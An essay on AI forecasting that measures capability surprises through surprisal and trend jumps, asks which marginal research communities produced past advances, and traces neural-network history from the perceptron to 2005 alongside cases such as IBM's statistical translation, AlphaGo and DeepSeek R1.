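# Which research communities produce AI capability surprises, and how forecasters should watch them

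## What counts as a capability surprise and a marginal community

AI forecasters try to put dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. They extend past trends in data such as test scores or computing power, and they collect judgments through surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms. Both methods have missed large advances, some of which came from researchers whom most of the field ignored. The best-known case is the neural network, which now underlies nearly every leading AI system.

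A forecaster who knows that history will want to know which neglected groups to follow today. Two quantities, often confused, are relevant: the share of breakthroughs that came from marginal groups, and the chance that any one marginal group will produce one. Outsiders could account for half of all breakthroughs while a given outsider group had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one, because there are so many such groups.

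Forecasters have asked for better early indicators. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up a research agenda using the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the items. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered and 12 rated the items. How best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance, at 4.62 out of 5. Which indicators are most useful scored 4.10, against an average of 3.83. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called sudden, discontinuous progress a particular challenge for anyone modelling AI, and they recommended scientometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, as a way to spot research that is speeding up. Only eight people scored the top question, and the ratings show what forecasters wanted to know, not whether any indicator works.

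### Symbolic AI, neural networks and benchmarks

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit rules and logical representations. For example, a programmer writing a medical system might enter the rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, along with hundreds of others. The program then chains these rules together to reach a diagnosis, and a person can read every step. But somebody has to write the rules, and nobody knows how to write good ones for recognising a cat.

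Connectionism is an approach to building intelligence in which a system made of simple, connected units learns the strength of the connections from data. The system is usually a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function: y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training compares the network's output with the right answer and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many adjustments, the network can label pictures or continue a text without anyone having written rules for either task. Deep learning, the modern form, stacks many layers of these units.

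A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and over time. The MATH benchmark contains competition problems, and the MMLU benchmark contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, is a looser sort of benchmark because its six problems change every year. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

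### Three measures of surprise

A capability surprise occurs when an AI system does something that recorded forecasts or past trends had suggested was unlikely or much further off. After AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that the result followed from the existing trend. The post started from the length of task that OpenAI's o3 model could complete 80% of the time, 20 minutes, and allowed nine months of progress with a doubling every three months. That gives 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. But six of the nine months are an assumed lag between what laboratories have and what they release. Without the lag, the same method gives 40 minutes and predicts failure. Someone who already knows the result can choose such assumptions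 to fit it without noticing, so an extrapolation like this counts only if its maker recorded it beforehand.

When a forecaster recorded a probability, the natural measure of surprise is surprisal. If the forecast gave probability p to what happened, the surprisal is −log₂(p), in bits. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2, and each further halving adds another. An outcome with 5 bits of surprisal is as surprising as five heads in a row from a fair coin.

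The Olympiad shows how this works. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise which, by Rose Hadshar's count, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question asked when an AI would win Olympiad gold. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. According to the institute's own review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Hence:

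−log₂(0.023) = 5.4 bits for the superforecasters

−log₂(0.086) = 3.5 bits for the domain experts

The difference of 1.9 bits means that the experts had given the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. The review also has figures for three benchmarks, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
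| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |

A reasonable convention is to count a result as a surprise if forecasters gave it a probability of 10% or less, which is 3.3 bits or more of surprisal. By that rule, the Olympiad result surprised both groups, the MATH and MMLU scores surprised only the superforecasters, and the QuALITY score surprised neither.

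The surprisals in each column can't simply be added to give totals of 15 bits and 9 bits, because surprisals add that way only when the events are independent, and better language models pushed up all four results together. Surprisal also depends on the number of possible answers. Someone who spreads belief evenly over ten years will record 3.3 bits whichever year the event arrives, and has no reason to be shocked. Comparing the surprisal with the average surprisal implied by the forecast corrects for this. For a yes-or-no question with forecast probability p, that average is −p log₂(p) − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which comes to 0.16 bits at 2.3% and 0.42 bits at 8.6%. Both groups' actual surprisals were many times higher than these averages.

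Forecasters often record only a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Surprise is then measured by the timing gap, the number of years between that median and the event. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a question on a public forecasting platform, concerned the equivalent contest in programming. The crowd of 42 forecasters had a median of 28 November 2025, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, a gap of about ten months. The crowd had put only a 25% chance on anything before 1 March, so the event carried more than 2 bits of surprisal. A timing gap means little without the spread of the forecast around the median. It also means little without the date the median was taken, since crowds revise their forecasts as the event approaches.

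A question's wording can make the comparison between forecast and result invalid. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has 284 forecasters, whose median date for the mathematical Olympiad is April 2026. Scoring them as nine months late on the July 2025 result would be wrong, because the winning systems were not open-source.

For older technologies there may be no forecast at all, only a series of past results. The research group AI Impacts measures what may be called the trend jump: how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. If the last record was x₀, the new one is x₁, the old rate of progress was r per year and t years have passed, then

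jump = (x₁ − x₀)/r − t

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that had grown by two units a year to 600, then reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above 100 as large. For exponential growth, the same calculation is done with logarithms.

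The advantage of the trend jump is that it needs no forecaster, but it does need a believable trend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that scores on one hard benchmark rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, a system scoring 30% soon afterwards would count as a jump of about 20 years. But benchmark scores commonly stay near zero, climb steeply and then flatten out near the top, so a straight line fitted to the flat beginning will make almost any later success look like a break from the trend. A short record raises the opposite doubt, that the jump may be understated. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, counts as a jump of under ten years, but that estimate rests on only two years of earlier contest data.

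Progress can also fall short of the forecast on any of the three measures. The term "capability surprise" covers only systems that did more than expected or did it sooner.

### A surprise to whom?

In the table above, the same four results surprised one group far more than the other. General forecasting skill does not explain the difference, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved tournament questions, which covered subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices. The domain experts did better on AI in particular, though this finding is uncertain. Hadshar lists only five to nine domain experts on the tournament's questions about the arrival of advanced AI, and the Olympiad figure may rest on a similarly small number.

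Accounts of an earlier contest disagree about who forecast worse. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and progress was faster than they predicted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters were furthest off, that Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The ranking evidently depends on who is counted as an "expert" and who as a "forecaster".

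How surprising a result is depends as much on when forecasters are asked as on which community they belong to. By the summer of 2025, people following AI mathematics had evidence that the 2022 forecasters lacked. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 Olympiad, which *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes as one point short of gold. The 2025 entry did show something new. People had to translate the problems into specialised languages for the 2024 entry, while the 2025 one, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*, worked in natural language from start to finish and within the contest's time limit. Still, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which appeared before the 2025 contest, already described the baseline as high. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that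 the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had managed. On that account, the gold medal depended partly on which problems the organisers set, and a close observer in June 2025 would probably have recorded far fewer than 5.4 bits of surprise.

Some people were hardly surprised. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that in 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy extrapolated from computers mastering chess in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s to their mastering theorem-proving by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on only two data points. The estimate now looks conservative. In a 2025 survey on AI progress, the median of 421 respondents, mostly early-career and expecting very capable AI soon, predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The actual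 score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. These respondents had the easier task of looking one year ahead rather than three, and they were less accurate on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

A description of a capability surprise is incomplete unless it names the forecasters and the date of their forecast. Anyone trying to learn from past surprises should also prefer those that surprised several independent groups, because a result that only one group failed to predict may be better evidence about that group than about AI.

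### Four kinds of marginality

A research community is a group of researchers who cite each other, share methods and meet at the same venues. It is marginal when it has little standing in the field it addresses. "Standing" can mean at least four things, and measuring each requires different data.

Low standing in leading venues is the most visible sign that a community is marginal. An analyst can measure the share of the community's submissions that the field's main conferences and journals accept, or count its members among their invited speakers and programme committees. Acceptance rates are better than paper counts, because a community with its own workshops and journals may choose not to submit to the main venues.

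A community may instead be marginal because it lacks money or computing power. Forecasters can measure this by comparing its grants, staff numbers and processor-hours with those of other groups in the field. University grants are often public, but companies seldom disclose what they spend on one team. A small budget also limits a theorist, who can work with very little computing power, less than it limits someone training a large neural network.

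Distance from the home discipline is about researchers' backgrounds. Their degrees and departments indicate it roughly, and the references in their papers indicate it more precisely. If physicists write about learning algorithms and nine in ten of their references are to physics, they are far from AI, even if they are eminent in physics.

A community can also be marginal because of its position in the citation network. Analysts often use a co-citation network, a map that links two papers when later papers cite them together. The simplest score, degree centrality, is the number of papers linked to a given paper divided by the number of other papers on the map, so a paper linked to 10 of 1,000 others scores 0.01. A community is marginal by this measure if its papers have low scores. New papers always look marginal at first because the links depend on later citations. A small group with few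 links may still be important if it is the only bridge between two large clusters. A separate score, betweenness, detects this by counting how many of the shortest paths across the map run through a given paper.

A group can be marginal on one of these measures and central on another. Google DeepMind, for example, came to mathematics from computer science, yet few mathematics departments could match its computing power. Forecasters would have caught its work on mathematics by watching for people from other disciplines, but not by watching only poorly resourced groups. The same laboratory is about as central to AI as a group can be, so the label "marginal" makes sense only in relation to a named field.

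Analysts also have to measure a community's marginality with figures from before its breakthrough. Citations, grants and invitations all follow success, so later figures will make the community look more central than it was.

In July 2026, RedNote, a Chinese company known for its social-media app, produced the first perfect Olympiad score by an AI, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Deciding whether RedNote was a marginal community would require its computing budget, publications and citation links from before the contest, because being known for something else is not one of the four measures. The result also did not set the company far apart, since *Hurtling through 2026* records that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 that year.

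## Judging whether a community is marginal: neural networks within AI, 1958 to 2006

Neural networks fell out of favour in AI twice before AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neural network researchers are the usual example of a marginal community that proved its critics wrong, but whether they were marginal depends on the year and on how one measures their standing within AI.

The story starts with the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, a history whose English title is *Neurons spike back*, describe the one hardware version that Rosenblatt built. The Mark I had 400 photocells for an eye. Random wiring linked them to a layer of intermediate units, and adjustable weights linked those units to the output. Each weight was a variable resistor with an electric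 motor to turn it. If y was the right answer and ŷ the machine's answer, both either 0 or 1, the weight on input xᵢ changed by

Δwᵢ = (y − ŷ)xᵢ

The rule changed the weights only after a wrong answer, moving them towards the right answer. If any setting of the weights could classify all the training examples correctly, the rule would eventually find one.

The US Navy paid for the work and publicised it. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to develop into a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Two other sizeable groups, one under Bernard Widrow at Stanford University and one at the Stanford Research Institute, also built neural network machines. Symbolic and neural network researchers still went to the same conferences in the early 1960s, so the neural network community was a rival to symbolic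 AI and not yet marginal.

### What the 1969 critique proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent several years studying the perceptron's limits and published the results in 1969 as a book, *Perceptrons*. The simplest of those limits concerns "exclusive or", a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single unit outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To get all four combinations of inputs right, it needs

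b ≤ 0 (both inputs off)

w₁ + b > 0 (only the first on)

w₂ + b > 0 (only the second on)

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 (both on)

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last line. So no weights can compute exclusive or, however long the machine trains. Exclusive or is the smallest case of parity, the problem of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert showed that larger perceptrons also had trouble with parity and with deciding whether a figure is in one piece.

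An extra layer removes the difficulty with exclusive or. One hidden unit can detect that at least one input is on and another that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But nobody had a good method for training the hidden units. Minsky and Papert offered no proof about multilayer networks, only what they called "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described testing that judgement as an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks of every kind were a dead end.

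*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran's 1991 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, tries to explain how a result about one-layer networks came to count against the whole approach. Olazaran interviewed 42 people, including Minsky, Papert, Widrow and former officials of the Office of Naval Research, but not Rosenblatt, who had died in 1971. Drawing on the sociology of science, he argues that any set of results allows more than one interpretation, and that a controversy closes when one side can no longer get the money, colleagues and equipment it needs to keep its interpretation credible. On this view, the belief that neural networks had failed resulted from the closing of the controversy rather than causing it.

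The dates partly support Olazaran. Money for the Stanford Research Institute's machine ran out in 1966, and the group moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Widrow's group was already applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. So two of the three main groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared, although its arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s. In 1970 Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected to the book on the grounds that enthusiasts did not consider a single-layer machine a typical perceptron, and that the more complex kinds remained mostly unexplored. By then Rosenblatt's group had few allies left to take up his objection.

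Money mattered too, though the evidence is mostly recollection. Marvin Denicoff, formerly of the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) was giving AI groups hundreds of thousands or even millions. At a memorial in 1971, one of Rosenblatt's Cornell colleagues recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, but that the money had dwindled, leaving him very little in his last months. A much-repeated statistic also implies that little was left for a perceptron group at Cornell, though sources disagree about what it measures. According to Cardon and colleagues, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI money that ARPA and the Air Force gave out between 1964 and 1974. Olazaran, citing the same earlier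 study, says that ARPA supplied about 75% of all American AI funding in that decade.

There is reason to discount Olazaran's conclusion somewhat, because the thesis assumes from the start that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. It could hardly have concluded that neural networks lost because they didn't work. Some of the interviews also suggest technical problems. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. The critics seem to have been right about the machines of the 1960s but to have shown very little about later ones. A forecaster in 1969 could reasonably have expected nothing from neural networks within five years, but had little basis for extending that forecast to fifty.

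Olazaran (1996) adds in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the field rewrote its official account of the dispute after neural networks revived. Most of the 42 interviews date from late 1989, when the revival was well under way, so they may reflect some of the same hindsight.

### Retreat in the 1970s and revival in 1986

Neural network research shrank to its lowest level in the 1970s, and most of what remained moved into neuroscience and psychology. Olazaran names a handful of researchers in the United States, including Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson, and finds that Europe was relatively stronger than in the perceptron years. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into maps. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland worked on associative memory, in which part of a pattern retrieves the whole.

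Neural network research looked more marginal in some countries than in others. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, in a report best known for the funding cuts that followed. He treated computer modelling of the nervous system as one of the three main parts of the subject and gave it as much attention as symbolic AI. An American survey of the field would probably not have done the same.

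Neural networks began their return to AI with a small meeting that Anderson and the British psychologist Geoffrey Hinton organised at La Jolla, California, in 1979. Anderson recalled that people had been doing similar work without knowing of each other. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network based on an analogy with statistical physics, which drew other physicists into the field. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the hidden layers that Rosenblatt had been unable to train.

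Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error. It calculates an error signal for each output unit and passes the signals backwards through the network's connections, so that hidden unit j receives

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ

Here δₖ is the error signal of unit k in the next layer, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and f′(zⱼ) is the slope of unit j's response at its current input. A hidden unit therefore gets a large signal if it has strong connections to units with large errors. Each weight into unit j then changes by −ηδⱼxᵢ, where η is a small step size and xᵢ is the input on that connection. The method needs units with a smooth response, because the perceptron's all-or-nothing step has zero slope almost everywhere, which would make the error signal zero.

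Seppo Linnainmaa had already formulated backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos in 1974, well before 1986. Olazaran found that early proponents met considerable resistance within AI.

The field then grew very fast. A physicists' meeting on neural networks drew 60 people in 1985 and 160 in 1986. At the 1986 meeting, in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker credited Widrow with work from 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there recognised him. The first big engineering conference, in San Diego in 1987, had 1,500 participants. Olazaran also reports that two MIT management researchers, Rappa and Debackere, used 2,740 abstracts to put the community at 200 people in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988 (*The emergence of a new technology*, 1989). The field had been "without a society to call its own", according to The Scientist's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot,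 Young Field*, but now two organisations were competing to run its conferences and journals.

Funders were more cautious than the crowds. DARPA's own study proposed $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year. One trade newspaper estimated that DARPA had spent $500 million on AI over the previous decade, about $50 million a year.

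### The second decline

The revival did not last. In 1992 a rival machine learning method appeared, the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. Its training problem is convex, meaning the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill is sure to reach the best solution. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and training can stop in a poor one. In image recognition, researchers typically wrote programs to extract features such as edges and textures, then gave those features to a support vector machine. This worked very well with the small datasets of the time.

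Cardon and colleagues date the second decline from 1995 to 2007. Institutional support became rare, and conferences rejected neural network papers. One computer-vision researcher remembered that only five laboratories in the world could train the networks. Another recalled that supporters of the rival method always objected that neural networks weren't convex. The three French researchers interviewed for this history had all taken part in the later revival, so they had reason to remember the opposition as narrow-minded. But the objection was mathematically correct, and few people could yet show that non-convexity didn't matter in practice.

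A small group around Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research was their main backer and, by this account, almost their only one. In 2004 it began a programme on neural computation and perception under Hinton.

### Counting citations

All this rests on memory, documents and a few counts of people. Cardon and colleagues also measured the rivalry from publication data. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science, a large citation database, for two sets of papers. The connectionist set, with 106,278 publications, used terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "backprop", "deep learning", "Boltzmann machine" and "Hopfield network". The symbolic set, with 65,522, used "expert system", "knowledge representation", "logic programming", "theorem prover", "minimax", "Lisp", "Prolog" and others. For each year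 from 1935 to 2005, the researchers counted the cited publications belonging to each set and plotted the ratio:

R = (C/N) / (S/N) = C/S

C and S are the connectionist and symbolic counts, and N is the number of publications in the whole database. Dividing each count by N corrects the separate curves for the growth of science, but N cancels out of the ratio.

Connectionist work leads by 1.6 to 1 in the two totals, but these are no use for judging the past because the search was run in 2018 and includes the many papers that followed AlexNet. In the yearly ratio, connectionist work leads in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic work leads from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work is clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

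A separate count gives similar timing. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) analysed 60 years of abstracts from Scopus, a competing database. It found an abrupt change of topics in both countries around 1990 and connected this to a surge of interest in neural networks.

The last part of the curve is odd because the ratio shows connectionism ahead from the mid-1990s, when its leading researchers were struggling to publish. Cardon and colleagues attribute the lead to deep learning, but that label came into use only about a decade later, and they themselves describe the field as being in a deep winter at the time.

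The search terms explain part of the contradiction. Any paper with "artificial neural network" in its title, abstract or keywords counts as connectionist. That includes a paper by an engineer who used a standard network to predict river levels or the strength of concrete, but contributed nothing to the method and had no contact with researchers such as Hinton who developed it. Such uses spread widely after 1986. The symbolic search can also pick up unrelated papers, because "minimax" is also common in statistics, and "planning" together with "logic" could match a paper about cities. The connectionist search leaves out the phrase "neural network" on its own and the word "connectionist", so it probably misses some of the early revival.

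A ratio can also rise because its denominator falls. If 1,000 connectionist works are cited every year while the symbolic count drops from 2,000 to 500, R goes from 0.5 to 2 without any connectionist gain. Symbolic AI did collapse at about the right time to have this effect. Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, had disappointed their buyers, and the companies selling them went bankrupt. Support vector machines, the method that was beating neural networks, are in neither set, so the ratio only compares neural networks with an approach that had already collapsed.

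The curve may also misrepresent how the field looked in a given year. It starts in 1935, two decades before anyone had built a perceptron, so its dates seem to be those of the cited works and not of the papers citing them. If so, a 2016 deep learning paper that cites a forgotten 1975 article raises the connectionist count for 1975. To reconstruct what a forecaster could have seen in 1990, one would have to remove every citing paper published after 1990.

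Cardon and colleagues also drew a co-citation map of the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". An algorithm that looks for tightly linked groups split the map in two, with Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton at the centre of one half and Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at the centre of the other. The map is good evidence that there were two communities, but much weaker evidence about which of them was marginal, because it pools all years up to 2018. It also places Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of support vector machines, on the connectionist side, so it does not show the conflict between neural networks and support vector machines, which was the one that mattered most around 2005.

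### The verdict at three dates

The table applies the four kinds of marginality to neural networks within AI. The last row has to use the yearly citation ratio, which counts cited works rather than links, as a proxy for a proper centrality score.

| Measure | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading venues | Marginal | Accepted | Marginal |
| Money and computing | Marginal | Funded, but well below symbolic AI | Marginal |
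| Home discipline | Far: neuroscience, psychology | Mixed: engineering, physics, computing | Near: computer science |
| Citations | Behind symbolic AI | Behind, shortly before the crossover | Ahead of symbolic AI |

All four rows agree only for 1975. Even for that year, the evidence on venues is Olazaran's judgment that these researchers were far from the main centres of activity, not a count of accepted papers.

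By 1990 the community was hard to call marginal. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on it that year, and most of the large American science agencies had neural network programmes. Yet the citation ratio still favoured symbolic AI. A forecaster relying on that measure alone would have kept treating neural networks as neglected for several years after they became fashionable.

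Most of the community also still came from outside AI. Olazaran reports a 1990 survey by Rappa and Debackere in which 34% of 700 neural network researchers came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences, 18% from computer science and only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Three quarters had joined since 1984, so the figures mostly describe people who arrived with the boom. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) therefore separated the pioneers from those who came once the field was respectable. A forecaster would need to do the same to tell which fields an idea came from and which later found it useful.

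In 2005 the measures contradict each other. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all worked in computer science departments, and neural networks were common in the literature as a whole. But the people trying to improve the method had little money and poor access to the best conferences. For forecasting capability surprises, the funding and conference rows of the table deserve more weight than the citation row, because they concern the people who might produce an advance rather than everyone who uses the existing method.

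### Marginal in AI but well represented elsewhere?

The common claim that neural networks were marginal only inside AI and flourished in other fields is partly true, but those other fields were different at each date.

In 1975 the other fields were neuroscience and psychology, where neural networks had a small following. Data from neuroscience also suggest that this following did not bring wide influence. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measured the range of topics covered by the papers citing a given work, and found that from the 1990s on, AI-related papers spread less widely within neuroscience than other papers did. For the 1970s and 1980s, the measure for AI-related papers fluctuates too much to support a firm comparison. The category also includes symbolic AI, so this is only indirect evidence about neural networks.

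The claim is wrong for 1990 because the community was no longer marginal within AI. It fits 2005 best, when neural networks were common in applied work but unwelcome at the leading machine learning conferences. A forecaster would have learned little from most of those applications, which used methods from the 1980s, except where they showed the method succeeding on a hard task at scale. For example, LeCun's networks at AT&T Bell Labs could read handwritten postal codes by 1989, and banks later used the same approach to read the amounts on cheques.

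Someone who followed only the main AI venues would have missed most of the early steps. Before 1986 these included Linnainmaa's and Werbos's versions of backpropagation, the models of self-organising nerve maps, Hopfield's network and the meeting at La Jolla. A forecaster could have seen the physicists' meeting grow from 60 people to 160 a year before the large meeting in San Diego. In 2004 the comparable early sign was a modest Canadian research grant. All of these were public or close to it, but a forecaster would have found them only by reading mathematics, physics and neuroscience. Many other small groups in those fields were also holding meetings and winning grants.

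## Tracing where other AI surprises came from

The history of neural networks suggests that ideas generally start in marginal communities and produce capabilities later, in whichever laboratory has the computing power and data to make them work. If this is right, a forecaster should read the work of small groups to learn what might become possible, and watch large groups to judge when it will happen. This section tests the pattern on six other well-known surprises. Because the sample includes only famous cases, it can show where successful ideas came from but not how many equally promising ideas failed.

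### A rule for coding the cases

Almost every AI method has an ancestor in some obscure department, and anyone who wants a marginal origin can keep going back until one turns up. The coding therefore follows a fixed rule:

- The originator is the group that first published the essential method and applied it to the same task, even if it worked badly.
- The builder is the group whose system first produced the surprising result.
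- A group was surprised if the result beat a forecast it had recorded, or a past trend. Astonishment afterwards is weaker evidence, and the table labels it "reactions".
- Ratings of marginality refer to the field the group was addressing, as things stood before the result.

The ratings measure how marginal each originator was by venue, money and home discipline. They omit citations, which would require a separate map of the literature as it stood before each result. A case fits the pattern if the originator was marginal on at least two of the three measures and a different, better-equipped group built the system. Requiring only one would be too lenient, since anyone who imports a method from another discipline is marginal by home discipline.

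The cases span five decades. IBM applied statistics to speech in the 1970s and to translation from 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and its AlphaFold won the protein-structure contests of 2018 and 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved many open mathematical conjectures.

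| Case | Originator (marginal on) | Builder (marginal on) | Who was surprised | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition and translation | Speech: IBM (discipline) and Carnegie Mellon (none). Translation: Warren Weaver (none) | IBM (discipline) | Computational linguists (reactions) | No |
| AlphaGo | Rémi Coulom, University of Lille (money, venues) | DeepMind (none) | Coulom himself (forecast) | Yes |
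| AlphaFold | Biologists in Heidelberg (none), then physicists (discipline) | DeepMind (discipline) | Protein-structure researchers (trend) | No |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (none) | OpenAI (none) | Language researchers (reactions) | No |
| R1 | OpenAI (none) | DeepSeek (money, next to American rivals) | Investors (share prices) | No |
| Proofs of 2026 | OpenAI (discipline, venues) | OpenAI and Anthropic (discipline, venues) | Mathematicians (reactions) | No |

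Several of these ratings are open to argument.

### Outsiders inside a rich company

IBM started its speech group in 1972. According to *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), the company worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition looked likely to use a lot more. At the start, only four members of the group knew anything about speech. Frederick Jelinek, who ran it, was an information theorist, and Robert Mercer, another member, had just finished a physics degree.

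They treated recognition as the decoding of a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker chooses words W, the machine receives sound A, and the program searches for the words that maximise

P(A|W) × P(W)

P(A|W) is the probability of hearing that sound if those were the words, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words. A linguist in the group had promised to write "a little grammar" for estimating P(W), but never did. The group estimated it by counting three-word sequences in IBM's internal correspondence. Many reasonable sequences never occur in a sample, so a raw count would give them zero probability. To avoid this, the program blended in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

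ARPA was funding a rival to IBM's speech project at the time, and Jelinek thought its best system was Dragon, built by Jim and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Like IBM, the Bakers used hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from noisy observations. Most of Dragon's competitors used templates and handwritten rules. IBM later hired both Bakers. So the statistical approach to speech was developed at both a very rich company and a leading AI department, and each was marginal in at most one respect.

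The best evidence that the field excluded IBM comes from translation. In 1987 the group applied the same equation to French and English, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Jelinek recalled that COLING, a major conference in computational linguistics, rejected the first results, and he quoted a reviewer who wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." Yet *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) presented IBM's method in the proceedings of that conference. Either the organisers overruled the reviewer or Jelinek was remembering a different submission. Two years later the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, invited Jelinek to give a keynote speech, so the field did not shut IBM out for long.

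Statistical translation was not a new idea either. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, traced it to a 1949 proposal by Warren Weaver, a very well-connected scientist who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme. Researchers dropped the proposal within a few years. Wilks (1993), a critic of IBM's approach, compared its return to that of connectionism, another theory he had been taught to regard as abandoned for good. Both became practical once computers and datasets had grown. A forecaster could look for such ideas directly by asking which abandoned methods failed for lack of computing power or data, without first deciding which communities are marginal.

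IBM's researchers were not confident either. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported that when a rival asked Mercer that year what he would do about the system's 15% error rate, Mercer replied that he did not know whether machine translation would succeed.

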